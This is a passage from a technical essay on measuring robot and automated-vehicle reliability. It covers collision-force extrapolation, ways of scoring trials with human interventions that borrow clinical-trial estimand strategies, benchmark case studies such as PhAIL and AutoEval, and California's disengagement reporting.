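where c and p come from the measurements. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope p, and the impact model predicts that p is 1. Suppose the team has tested up to 0.5 m/s, measured 224 N there, and found that p lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The predicted force at 1.0 m/s is then between about 390 and 510 N. At 2.0 m/s the range widens to between 680 and 1,180 N, and that still assumes that nothing about the collision changes.

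The best check is to fit the curve without the fastest speed and see whether it predicts the results at that speed. Svarny and colleagues instead fitted a curve for each arm to nine positions and three speeds between 0.20 and 0.40 m/s, then tested it at other positions and at the speeds in between. They measured 934 impacts in total. For one arm, a UR10e, the predictions were never more than 6.4% off. This is good evidence that the curve works within the tested range.

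The same curve fails badly outside that range. For a point 70 cm from the UR10e's base and 14 cm above it, the published formula gives 279 N at 0.2 m/s and 493 N at 0.4 m/s, but only 364 N at 1.0 m/s, even though a faster arm should hit harder. Svarny and colleagues didn't propose using the formula at such speeds, but the example shows that a curve can pass a strict test at intermediate speeds and still give absurd results at higher ones.

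Sensor limits can distort the fit as well. The same researchers discarded 21 of 345 UR10e impacts because their forces exceeded the measuring device's 500 N limit. Removing the strongest impacts makes fast collisions look milder than they are. An analyst should keep the discarded impacts as censored values of at least 500 N, and likewise treat forces that a protective stop has cut short as censored.

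The fit also needs repeated measurements. In that study, impacts at the same position and speed differed by only about 1 N. But in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s averaged 98 N with a spread of 44 N, partly because the stop command came at slightly different moments. With that much variation, a single impact at each speed could easily give the wrong slope.

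### When to stop extrapolating

A new kind of failure is the clearest reason to stop, because the curve contains no information about it. The team should also stop if a measured force falls well outside the prediction, if the sensor reaches its limit, or if the robot starts using a different control or stopping method. In each case, the team needs to find the cause and collect new data before going faster.

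The stop setting that gives the lower collision force can change within a narrow range of speeds. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* compared two stop settings on a heavy industrial arm. At one position, a category 1 stop gave lower forces at low speeds, but a category 2 stop gave lower forces above 0.3 m/s. At 0.4 m/s, one impact moved the table that held the measuring device. With only one measurement per condition, the reversal could be due to chance, but a team that had tested only at low speed wouldn't have known to check for it.

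A cautious rule is to extrapolate only the severity of contacts that have already occurred, and by no more than one step, or about 40% in speed. Even one step is too far for the failure rate. In Enwerem and colleagues' simulation, the hand-written program's success rate fell from 80% of episodes at 2.25 times normal speed to 29% at 2.5 times, an 11% increase in speed.

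## Counting an intervention as a failure, a success or a censored trial

A laboratory that has logged every intervention still has to decide how to score the trials in which they happened. Suppose the table-clearing arm makes 20 attempts. It clears the table unaided in 11, fails unaided in 3 and gets help from the operator in the other 6. After the help, it finishes the job in 5 of those 6. The laboratory could report any of three success rates:

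| Scoring rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count help as failure | 11/20 | 55% |
| Count completion with help as success | 16/20 | 80% |
| Drop the trials with help | 11/14 | 79% |

The 55% is the share of attempts that the arm completed without help, which matters to a canteen that wants to run it overnight with no staff. The 80% is the share in which the table was cleared with or without help, which matters if an operator will always be nearby. The 79% is the arm's success rate in the 14 attempts where nobody stepped in. It estimates how the arm would do alone only if the six helped attempts would have gone like those 14, and it is too high if the operator helped because the arm was failing. The 80% and 79% are close by coincidence. If the arm had finished only two of the six helped attempts, the 80% would drop to 65%, while the 79% would stay the same.

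The choice of rule can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second arm succeeds unaided in 14 of 20 attempts, fails in 5, and finishes the remaining one with help. Its success rate is 70% if help counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 74% if the helped attempt is excluded. The second arm beats the first under the first rule and loses under the other two.

### Five strategies from clinical trials

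Drug trials have a similar problem when a patient testing one painkiller also takes another, because later pain scores reflect both drugs. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, covers such cases in E9(R1), its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The addendum defines "intercurrent events" as events after the start of treatment that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Examples are taking extra medication, stopping treatment and dying. In a robot trial, a takeover is an intercurrent event, but reaching the planned end of the trial is not, so a time limit produces ordinary missing data.

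ICH asks researchers to define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before the trial starts. It describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each corresponds to a different question about the arm:

| Strategy | Question about the arm | Answer from the 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How often does the table get cleared when help is available? | 80% |
| Composite | How often does the arm clear it without help? | 55% |
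| Hypothetical | How often would the arm clear it if nobody could help? | Between 55% and 85% |
| While on treatment | How often does the arm fail before anyone helps? | 15% |
| Principal stratum | How often does it succeed from starting positions where neither of two arms would need help? | Unknown |

The treatment-policy strategy uses the final outcome whether or not an operator helped, so it tests the arm and operator together. The laboratory has to let the arm continue after an intervention, because an attempt that ends there has no later outcome to use.

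The composite strategy counts the intervention itself as a failure, so nobody has to guess what would have happened without it. But it counts a light nudge the same as a smashed glass. ICH says that the score for an event should reflect how bad it was for the patient, and a laboratory could likewise score a nudge better than a breakage. The composite rate also depends on how cautious the operator is. If two of the six interventions were unnecessary, the arm would have succeeded alone in 13 of 20 trials, or 65%.

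Anyone planning to remove the operator wants the hypothetical answer. It is 55% if all six helped attempts would have failed and 85% if all six would have succeeded. To claim at least 75% for the arm alone, the laboratory would have to show that at least four of the six would have succeeded. This is what ICH calls a tipping point analysis, which looks for the assumption at which a conclusion changes. ICH also warns that the wording of the scenario can be ambiguous. "Without intervention" could mean that no operator was there or that the arm never got into difficulty, and only the first meaning applies to the unstaffed canteen.

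Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) object in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that some hypothetical scenarios can never occur, such as withholding rescue medication from patients who need it, so researchers can't estimate the effect under reasonable assumptions. This objection is weaker for robots, because a laboratory can swap the wine glasses for plastic ones and let the arm fail, and a company may later remove the operator. With plastic glasses, the laboratory could also decide at random whether to help. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes this design for AI agents, with a random choice of whether to intervene at each eligible point in a task.

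The while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the help. Three of the 20 attempts failed by then, which gives a failure rate of 15%. The arm alone could succeed less than 85% of the time, because attempts that received help might have failed without it. ICH also recommends reporting when the events happened, because a treatment can change how long patients stay on it. A robot that alarms its operator early gets stopped early, so it has less time to fail and may look safer than a smoother robot. Hernán and colleagues consider this strategy a way of handling data rather than a definition of what to estimate.

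Dropping or censoring the helped attempts can hide the same problem. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) points out that researchers who censored patients at such events may have unintentionally estimated what would happen if the events never occurred. A reader who takes the 79% as the arm's success rate without an operator is treating it as this kind of estimate.

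The principal-stratum strategy compares two treatments only among patients who would have no intercurrent event on either. For two robot arms, the equivalent is to compare them only from starting positions where neither would need help. Selecting the attempts in which nobody helped would not isolate these positions, because operators may have stepped in at the hard positions with one arm and not the other. Hernán and colleagues object that nobody can identify these patients in the real world. The equivalent positions are easier to identify in a laboratory, where both arms can be run from the same starting position, although a repeat may go differently. The result would still leave out the positions where an arm needs help, which usually matter most for safety.

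Hernán and colleagues prefer to start from the decision and describe the treatment in enough detail to say what counts as following it. A patient who stops taking a drug because of serious side effects may still be following the protocol, but one who stops out of dislike for the doctor is not. Similarly, if the canteen will employ someone to free the arm whenever it jams, freeing it during a test is part of the system. A stop for a fire alarm is not part of the system, so the laboratory can safely censor that attempt.

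### Time to success in PhAIL

A success rate also does not measure how long the robot takes. PhAIL, the benchmark that Arkhangelskiy built around the Kaplan-Meier estimator, measures speed and reliability together. It covers about 990 episodes of moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. In 396 of them, a person controlled the arm remotely as a reference. The rest tested four robot control programs: OpenPI from Physical Intelligence, GR00T from NVIDIA, SmolVLA from Hugging Face, and ACT, the only one not pretrained on other data.

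Each episode contains several items, with a time limit of 30 seconds per item. For every item the arm places, the analysis records T, the time since the previous placement. It sets T to infinity if an item falls outside the workspace, if the arm drops an item that is still lying there when the episode ends, or if an attempt leads to a safety stop (an emergency stop by the operator). The analysis censors an attempt if it runs out of time or the operator ends it for another reason.

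The result is a curve F(t), the estimated probability that the arm places an item within t seconds. An infinite T never counts as placed, so the curve levels off below 100% if the arm has unrecoverable failures. The restricted mean time summarises the curve by averaging T, with anything above a cap τ counted as τ:

restricted mean = ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt, from 0 to τ

The mean time between failures or assists is

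MTBF/A = restricted mean / (1 − F(τ))

Suppose an arm places three items in 20, 40 and 60 seconds and drops a fourth on the floor. With a cap of 240 seconds, the restricted mean is (20 + 40 + 60 + 240)/4 = 90 seconds. A quarter of the attempts failed, so the MTBF/A is 90/0.25 = 360 seconds. With a cap of 120 seconds, the restricted mean is 60 seconds and the MTBF/A is 240 seconds. Raising the cap makes the same arm look slower but more reliable. Arkhangelskiy found the same trade-off in the real data with caps from 30 to 240 seconds.

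Most of the six minutes is also artificial, because the formula counts the drop as taking the full 240 seconds. If the arm dropped the fourth item after 10 seconds, it had worked for only 130 seconds in total when it failed.

The term "assists" can mislead readers too. *Introducing PhAIL*, the benchmark's launch post, gives OpenPI a mean time between failures or assists (MTBF/A) of 4.0 minutes and concludes that it needs operator intervention every four minutes. But the later paper reports safety stops in only 4.2% of OpenPI's episodes. A typical episode lasts up to four minutes, so this is roughly one stop every hour and a half. Nearly all the events counted in the four-minute figure must be something other than safety stops, such as dropped items or attempts that took too long.

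### Four programs and three winners

The ranking of the four programs depends on the measure:

| Measure | OpenPI | GR00T | ACT | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted mean time per item | 77.7 s | 77.2 s | 100.9 s | 165.8 s |
| Speed relative to the human reference | 13.8% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Chance of placing an item faster than the human | 10.0% | 9.5% | 13.4% | 2.7% |
| Items dropped outside the workspace | 4.2% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
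| Episodes with a safety stop | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 18.6% |

GR00T has the lowest restricted mean time and the highest success rate within 30 seconds. OpenPI has the highest speed relative to the human, averaged across kinds of object, and ACT is the most likely to beat the human on a given item. The differences between OpenPI and GR00T are small enough to be due to chance. ACT's change in rank between measures reflects a real difference, because it places some items very quickly but falls behind on the rest.

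ACT also has the fewest safety stops and the most items dropped outside the workspace. Someone who counted only interventions would consider it the most reliable of the four. The safety-stop rates are uncertain, because the main results list 2.0% for ACT and 18.6% for SmolVLA, while an appendix to the same paper lists 0% and 12.2%. The figures may come from different samples, but the gap is large enough to matter in a comparison.

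### When an operator gives up

Censoring the attempts that an operator gave up on can badly distort the Kaplan-Meier curve. Suppose that in ten attempts, an arm places four items at 20 seconds and three more at 40 seconds, and the operator gives up on three hopeless attempts at 30 seconds. The curve rises to 40% at 20 seconds and then to 100% at 40 seconds, because every attempt still under way succeeded. The restricted mean is 32 seconds. If we instead give the three hopeless attempts an infinite time, the curve stops at 70% and the restricted mean, with a cap of 240 seconds, rises to 92 seconds.

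This is a realistic risk, since people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to step in when a robot stalled. PhAIL limits the problem by allowing the operator to intervene only with a safety stop and by not revealing which program is running. Operators therefore can't favour a program, but they can still react to what they see the arm doing. A laboratory that copied the statistical method but let its operators end attempts freely could get badly inflated results.

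Counting every safety stop as an infinite time has the opposite risk. The launch post describes operators stopping arms that tried to put one bin inside the other or push the bins off the table. Few of those attempts would have recovered, but a nervous operator might stop an arm that was about to succeed, and the analysis would record a permanent failure.

Even PhAIL's time limit can cause informative censoring, because it applies to the whole episode rather than to each item. If an arm takes 200 of its 240 seconds on the first item, the limit censors the second attempt if it isn't finished within 40 seconds. Items in the same episode share a layout, and their times had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71, so the second item would probably have been slow too. The estimator instead treats it like an average attempt that is still unfinished after 40 seconds, which makes the robot look somewhat too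 fast. Time ran out in 64% to 89% of episodes, depending on the program, so this could affect much of the data. Arkhangelskiy resamples whole episodes to account for the correlation when calculating uncertainty, but this doesn't remove the bias from the curve. A separate time limit for each item would remove this source of bias.

A laboratory can analyze operator-ended attempts twice, once as censored and once with their completion times set to infinity. If the programs differ by more than chance and their ranking is the same both times, it doesn't depend on how likely those attempts were to succeed. A thorough check would also use different assumptions for different programs, because operators may have given up too early on one program and with good reason on another.

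### Measuring help and success together

Many laboratories avoid choosing one score by reporting two. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* gives formulas for both. For N trials of T time steps each,

intervention rate = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ mᵢₜ

success under intervention = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

where mᵢₜ is 1 if someone is intervening at step t of trial i and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ is 1 if trial i ends in success. Success under intervention is the 80% from the opening example. It does not depend on who did the work, so a person who controls the arm from start to finish could give it a score of 100%, with an intervention rate that is also 100%.

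A robot can easily improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Suppose the arm asks for help in 6 of its 20 attempts, and the help takes up 10% of the time in each. The intervention rate is 3%. The developers then make it ask sooner. It now gets help in 12 attempts, for 15% of the time in each, which raises the intervention rate to 9%. It completes 19 of the 20 attempts, 11 with help and 8 without.

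| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success under intervention | 80% | 95% |
| Intervention rate | 3% | 9% |
| Success without help | 55% | 40% |

The arm may clear tables no better or worse than before. A developer could also get an intervention rate of zero by preventing the arm from requesting help. The survey therefore recommends reporting what triggers a request for help and which data the developers used to set that threshold.

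The same log can give different intervention rates depending on whether steps are pooled or averaged by trial. *UniIntervene* (2026) pools them, dividing all the intervention steps by all the robot's steps. If a person helps for 50 of 100 steps in one trial and for none of 900 steps in another, averaging the trials gives 25% and pooling the steps gives 5%. *UniIntervene* reports 57% less human intervention than an earlier method and 8.6% higher average success on five real tasks. But it measured interventions during training and success at the end, so these figures don't show how much help the finished robot needs.

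The number of interventions can also be a poor measure of how much work people did. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compared two rules for a robot that practised without routine resets. People intervened five times under one rule and six times under the other, but human time per success was 2.3 seconds under the first and 10.4 seconds under the second. The difference was mostly unrelated to the rules. The experimenters paused the session clock whenever a person was helping and logged that time separately, so that a helper's slowness would not be counted as the robot's.

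### Choosing the count before the test

How to count an intervention should depend on whether someone will be there to help when the robot is in use. If nobody will be, the main score should count help as failure, and the range of scores the robot might have had without help should appear next to it. If a helper will always be there, the main score should count completion with help as success and be reported with the human time required. A laboratory can also use different strategies for different events, as ICH allows, if it records the reason for each intervention.

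The laboratory should write the rule down before the first trial, since afterwards it will know which rule gives the best number. For the overnight canteen, the rule might be:

> A trial starts when the arm receives its instruction and succeeds if the arm clears the table within four minutes without help. Any touch, takeover or stop prompted by the arm's behaviour counts as a failure. If the operator stops a trial for an unrelated reason, such as a fire alarm, we report it and repeat the trial from the same starting position.

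The definition of a trial's start determines which stops are in the denominator. *EndoRSI* (2026) tested four control programs for an endoscope robot on three specimens, with 84 attempts in total, and counted all three emergency stops during those attempts as failures. It excluded two more emergency stops that ended movement checks before the experiment, so its best program kept a score of 21 out of 21. The exclusion is defensible, and the paper disclosed it. If both checks had counted against that program, its score would have been 21 out of 23, or 91%.

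ICH also asks for the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group, and for a formal amendment if the estimand changes during the trial. A robot laboratory can do most of this in one sentence by publishing the counts behind its score: 11 unaided successes, 3 unaided failures, 5 completions with help and 1 failure despite help. Readers can then calculate a success rate that treats interventions differently.

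## What robot-learning papers report about interventions and resets

Readers can recalculate a success rate only from the runs that a paper counts. Often a single operator decides which runs count, while also setting up the scene, guarding the robot and scoring the runs.

### Where a failure can disappear

In a typical evaluation on a real robot, the operator arranges the objects, starts the program and watches with a hand near the stop button. The run ends when the robot finishes, time runs out or the operator stops it. The operator then records a success or failure, puts the objects back and starts the next run. According to *FailBench* (2026), a test of automatic judges of robot success, researchers typically compare programs on 20 to 30 real-world trials.

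With the table-clearing arm, a failure could disappear at several moments:

| Moment | What the operator does | What the results may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Puts the glasses where the arm usually copes | Failures from harder positions |
| Just after the start | Aborts an awkward start and tries again | A run that was heading for failure |
| During the run | Nudges a plate back within reach | The miss that pushed it away |
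| Before a collision | Stops the arm to save the gripper, then repeats the run | The collision and the whole run |
| After a motor fault | Excludes the run as a hardware problem | The impact that caused the fault |
| At the end | Steadies a rocking glass and resets the table | The breakage |

An operator can do all of this in good faith. Stopping a run to save an expensive gripper is part of the job, and it distorts the results only if the run goes unrecorded. Suppose the operator starts 60 runs to get 50 clean trials, and 40 of the 50 succeed. The paper reports an 80% success rate, but if the ten discarded runs would all have failed, the arm's real rate was 67%.

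Some exclusions are reasonable. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) compares five programs on 28 arrangements of objects, with three trials each. The researchers disclosed that they had excluded five other arrangements, in which a lid started on a mat, because they couldn't reproduce them reliably. They made this choice before scoring, so the scores can't have influenced it. The remaining arrangements could still be easier than the full set if a lid is hard to pick up from a mat.

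### Resets as hidden interventions

A reset determines how hard the next trial will be. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that succeeded 86% of the time overall, with 95% of its failures in 25% of the starting positions. If every position is equally likely, that program succeeds about 99% of the time in the easier three quarters and 47% in the hard quarter. An operator who tends to put objects in the easier positions could therefore raise the score by up to 13 percentage points without changing the robot.

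Completion rates also vary with the robot's surroundings. In PhAIL, the bin-picking benchmark, Arkhangelskiy varied which side of the workspace the external camera and the destination bin were on. GR00T's completion rate was 57.8% when they were on the same side and 35.6% when they were on opposite sides, where another bin partly blocked the camera's view.

Resets can also undo damage the robot has done. If a robot knocks a cube out of reach, someone normally puts it back before the next trial, and nobody counts this as help. The robot in *Practice Is Not Free* practised without routine resets, so the same action counted as an intervention. Under one of the two rules in that experiment, a single repair took 130 seconds, more than half of the human time. A robot working alone would have to fetch the cube itself or stop working.

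### Automatic resets and scoring in AutoEval

In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) gave most of the operator's job to software. They used small robot arms to test six programs on five tasks: opening and closing a drawer, moving a plastic eggplant into a sink or a basket, and folding a cloth. At the end of each run, the system uses a vision-language model to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" from the camera image. Another program then puts the objects back. If it fails repeatedly, the system messages a person on call.

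During a 24-hour test of about 850 runs, people had to step in three times, to reposition objects or the arm. That count covers only human help. When a motor fails, the software restarts it, repeats the trial and leaves the failed attempt out of the results. Zhou and colleagues report that many runs had motor failures because the arm hit its surroundings too hard. Those impacts are mistakes by the program under test, so excluding these attempts could overstate the success rate of a program that often hits things. Users get a report that includes the number of motor restarts, which they could count as failures.

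The test cells also prevent some failures through protections that few kitchens would have. Software keeps the arm inside a boundary and limits each joint's effort. Tape holds the drawer and cloth to the table, and plastic wrap over one of the containers keeps the gripper from jamming.

AutoEval's scoring is good but slightly overcounts successes. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 runs of one eggplant task and found three that the system had wrongly scored as successes after a failed reset, presumably because the eggplant was still in the sink when the next run began. Over all programs and tasks, AutoEval recorded 408 successes in 1,500 runs, compared with 379 in the human evaluation. The counts differed for 12 of the 30 combinations of program and task, and AutoEval's was higher in ten of them. The largest gap was in cloth folding, where AutoEval counted 12 successes in 50 runs for one program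 and people counted 3.

The other 18 counts match exactly. Ten of these are zeros, but the remaining eight would be very unlikely to all match if people had scored separate runs. They may instead have rescored some of the automatically scored runs, which would test the automatic scoring but not the automatic resets.

A final image also can't show how the robot did the task, so a drawer that the arm rammed open may look the same as one it opened gently. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* that scoring only the final positions of objects reveals little about safety and can exaggerate performance.

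An automatic judge that is accurate in one laboratory may not be accurate in another. Zhou and colleagues required their classifiers to be more than 95% accurate, but measured this on images from their own scenes. *FailBench* points out that earlier evaluations of such judges each used a single source of data. Arkhangelskiy's automatic detector had the harder task of counting every item the arm placed, and its count matched the operator's in only 573 of 995 episodes. A person reviewed the other 422.

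### Interventions during training and in the final test

Many robots learn from human corrections, so a paper can describe hundreds of interventions in training even if the final test had none. The two need separate counts because interventions in training are part of the work of teaching the robot, while those in the final test directly affect what its success rate means.

Ankile and colleagues evaluate their robot separately from correcting it. In each round, the robot first attempts 50 evaluation episodes without help. An operator then supervises another 50 or 100 episodes and corrects the robot when it fails. Robot and operator together completed 98% of the supervised episodes, so this figure doesn't measure the robot's performance alone. The share of supervised episodes that needed a correction wouldn't measure its normal performance either, because the method deliberately starts some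 episodes from positions where the robot has just failed.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, tried to standardise the corrections themselves. They compared four training methods on eight tasks, and the same person operated every method within a task. The operator had a written protocol:

1. Take over completely for the first three to five episodes.
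2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, take over earlier in the next episode.
4. If it fails five episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task.

Using one operator ensures that differences between people, such as novices and experts, aren't mistaken for differences between methods. The operator still has to judge what counts as badly off course, and Zhao and colleagues concede that people can't follow the protocol strictly in practice.

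The drawback is that the results may depend on that one person. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a skilled and an unskilled operator on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. Late in training, their method averaged about 74% success and was fairly stable. A method that only imitates the operator averaged 63%, and its lower confidence limit fell as low as 40%. This suggests that imitation depends more on the operator's skill, but with one training run per person, the difference could also be luck.

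Zhao and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the robot finishes without help. They say that earlier work counted successes whether or not a person had intervened, so readers shouldn't compare the training curves directly. The protocol also affects the curves, because the operator takes over in every opening episode and none of them can count as a success.

The 15-trial tests after training are better evidence of what the robot can do. With the new method, the robot hung a decorative knot on a hook in all 15 trials, but in only 8 of 15 when someone moved the knot just before the robot grasped it.

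### The 2024 recommendations

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers testing robots write detailed success criteria in advance and match the starting conditions with image overlays or marks on the table. The evaluator should alternate between programs without knowing which is running, and should not be the person who demonstrated the task to the robot. Papers should give the number of trials, analyse the uncertainty and describe the failures.

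Starting conditions can affect a robot's success rate. In one reported example, a shirt-folding program succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions, but failed all eight runs from the same positions after someone reorganised the laboratory.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues' reporting list has no entry for interventions, emergency stops, resets or excluded runs. In their pancake-flipping example, the three programs had 18, 17 and 23 runs, and they don't explain the difference. The schedule may simply have been uneven, but discarding runs could also produce unequal totals. Their example report counts a run as successful if an energy bar ends up on a tray, even if the robot hit something else on the way. They state this openly, and they count collisions separately in the pancake example.

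Researchers have followed the advice unevenly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that include a real-robot experiment, 19 don't give the number of trials. About two thirds of the papers from 2025 onward state a trial count, up from three fifths before, but the median has stayed near 20 trials per condition since 2024. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 real-robot papers from 2023 to 2025 and found no confidence intervals or paired statistical tests in any of them. He contrasts them with a study by the Toyota Research Institute, where Kress-Gazit and colleagues also work. That study used 50 real trials per condition and reported both confidence intervals and paired tests.

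Blind or randomised comparison seems to be becoming more common. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) ran the competing programs back to back in random order to reduce operator bias, and three of the 2026 papers in the next table used blind evaluation.

Safe stopping and recovery have received less attention. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, classified 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work that remains when moving them to a new robot. They put none in the safety and recovery category and concluded that this area has not yet become a central research target. They also proposed that papers report the work behind a success rate.

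### Eight papers from 2025 and 2026

All eight papers include tests on real robots. They are not a random sample, and they describe their procedures in some detail, so reporting in the typical paper is probably worse. An empty cell doesn't prove that a paper left the detail out, since it may be in an appendix, a video or published code.

| Paper | Interventions | Resets | Emergency stops | Exclusions | Operator |
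|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini Robotics* | | | | | Runs programs in random order |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3 in 24 hours | Automatic | | Trials with motor failures | Person on call |
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of steps in training; help rules out success | | | | Same person for all methods in a task |
| Chen and colleagues | | | Button within reach in every trial | | Supervisor present; experimenter scores from video |
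| Arkhangelskiy | Safety stops only | Camera and bin positions logged | Rate for each program | Episodes without successes stay in | Blind to the program |
| *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* | | Matched to photographs | | Five arrangements | Blind to the program |
| Ankile and colleagues | None in evaluation | Objects placed from a diagram | | | Blind evaluation |
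| *Practice Is Not Free* | 11, with human time | Repairs counted as interventions | | | |

Among the entries on emergency stops, a stop rate for each program is much more useful than a note that a button was within reach, because the note shows only that the robot had protection and not how often the operator used it. The operator column has a similar gap, because it doesn't link individual trials to individual people.

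### A table that a paper could fill in

A short table could cover most of these gaps. It should include the limits on each run as well as the interventions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes, for example, that evaluations of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark allowed the robot different numbers of actions. Here is a completed version for an invented 50-trial test of the table-clearing arm:

| Item | Entry |
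|---|---|
| Success rule, fixed in advance | Table clear within four minutes, no help, nothing broken |
| Protection | Top speed 0.5 m/s; protective stop at 50 N; operator with emergency stop |
| Starting positions | 25 arrangements, two trials each, matched to photographs |
| Runs started | 56 |
| Runs excluded and repeated | 6: three motor faults after the arm hit the table, one motor fault without contact, one fire alarm, one wrong arrangement |
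| Successes without help | 36 |
| Failures without intervention | 7: four dropped forks, three timeouts |
| Emergency stops | 4, each as the gripper approached a glass |
| Protective stops | 2, both at the force limit |
| Physical help | 1: operator moved a cup back within reach, and the arm finished |
| Glasses broken | 0 |
| Resets | About one minute between runs; two gripper repairs, 25 minutes in total |
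| Operators | A: 25 trials, three emergency stops; B: 25 trials, one emergency stop |
| Scoring | Third person, from video |
| Interventions in training | 212, none in the counts above |
| Public records | Video and logs of all 56 runs |

The success rate is 36 out of 50, or 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 83%. Dropping the seven trials with interventions would raise it to 84%. Counting the three motor faults after collisions as failures would lower it to 68%. A reader can work out all of these figures from the table, but not from "72% over 50 trials" alone.

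No glasses broke, but by the rule of three, the breakage rate could still be as high as 6%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that trials may not be independent if they share a setup or an operator, which would weaken that limit. Even if the trials are independent, the limit applies only to the arm and its operator together. If each of the four emergency stops saved a glass, the arm alone would have broken a glass in at least 8% of the trials.

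## Disengagement reporting for automated vehicles

Robotics laboratories can choose whether to publish their interventions, but for more than a decade California required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report some of theirs. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published these disengagement reports every year, and people used them to compare companies, partly for lack of a better measure. Claims Journal (2020) called the data the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. On 28 April 2026, California replaced the disengagement reports with reports on system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking.

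### The old definition

California's testing programme began in 2014. Companies could test cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat, and they reported disengagements once a year. Their reports gave only monthly totals until December 2017, and the date of each event after that.

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Companies also had to describe the cause in plain language, give the type of road and record whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement.

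Under this definition, a driver who switched the automation off at the depot had nothing to report. But when the California DMV abolished the rule, it wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the section had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Companies could reasonably disagree about what to count, since the department's own description of the rule was broader than the definition.

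The definition didn't specify who decides whether safe operation required a takeover, or when they decide. A driver has a second or two, while the company can replay the event in simulation weeks later. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, wrote in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that safety drivers learn to disengage whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, and that many takeovers therefore turn out to be unnecessary.

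A "failure" was just as hard to define. Modern software constantly checks itself, and Templeton noted that most failed checks cause no safety problem. A test car may still hand over control as a precaution, so a company that added self-checks could report more failures without its car driving any worse.

Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles and the automation switches off 400 times:

| Reason | Events |
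|---|---|
| Routine, such as the end of a shift | 300 |
| Driver was uneasy, but a replay shows the car would have coped | 80 |
| Software detected a fault and handed over | 15 |
| Software missed an object and the driver took over | 5 |

Counting all 400 disengagements gives 250 miles per disengagement. Excluding the routine ones gives 1,000 miles, and also excluding those cleared in replay gives 5,000. The car looks 20 times better under the narrowest count than under the broadest.

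Real differences can be even larger, judging by Waymo's own figures. Its 2019 Phoenix data include more than 27,000 disengagements of every kind, or at least one every 226 miles. In California, it reported one every 12,100 miles between December 2017 and November 2019. The roads and dates differ, but the definition of a disengagement probably accounts for most of a gap this large.

### The last annual figures

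The California DMV's final annual release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), covered December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* gives figures for three companies that together drove about half of the test miles in that period. The last column of this table uses the older California data on Waymo and Zoox.

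| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Same measure, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 1,686 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 12,100 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | |

Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements. If the disengagements came at random, about a third of the gaps between them would have been longer than 700 miles. The average therefore does not support the conclusion by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of Uber's robotaxi plans, that the cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention.

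The totals leave out a lot of driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements in simulation, on private roads, in other states or under deployment permits, which allow commercial service. They also did not report on systems that require a person to watch the road constantly, which are those below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale. Tesla is missing for this reason: CBT News reports that Tesla's California ride service uses human drivers with driver-assistance software. According to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* in Mexico Business News, the company reported no test miles in the state for six years.

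Trends are also misleading because the reports exclude deployment. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), notes that reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo moved more of its driving from testing to deployment. The driving that a company trusts most is therefore the first to leave the data. This may help explain why Waymo's 19,234 miles per disengagement in 2025 is lower than the 29,945 that Crowe (2021) reported for 2020 in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The remaining tests may have involved newer software or harder places.

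### Why miles per disengagement does not rank safety

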